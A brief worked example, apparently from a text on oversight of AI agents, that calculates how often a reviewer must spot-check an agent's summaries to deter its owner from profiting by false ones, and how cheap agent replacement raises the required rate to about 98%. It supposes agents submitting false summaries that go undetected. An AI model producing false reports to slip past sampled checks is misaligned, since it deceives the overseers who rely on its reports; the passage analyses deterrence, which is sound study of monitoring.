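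Suppose an agent's owner gains 400 from a false summary that goes undetected, but loses a reputation worth 20,000 if the agent is caught. Testing 2% of summaries is then enough to deter cheating. If the owner can replace a disgraced agent for 10, the reputation is worth only 10, and the reviewer would have to test about 98% of summaries.
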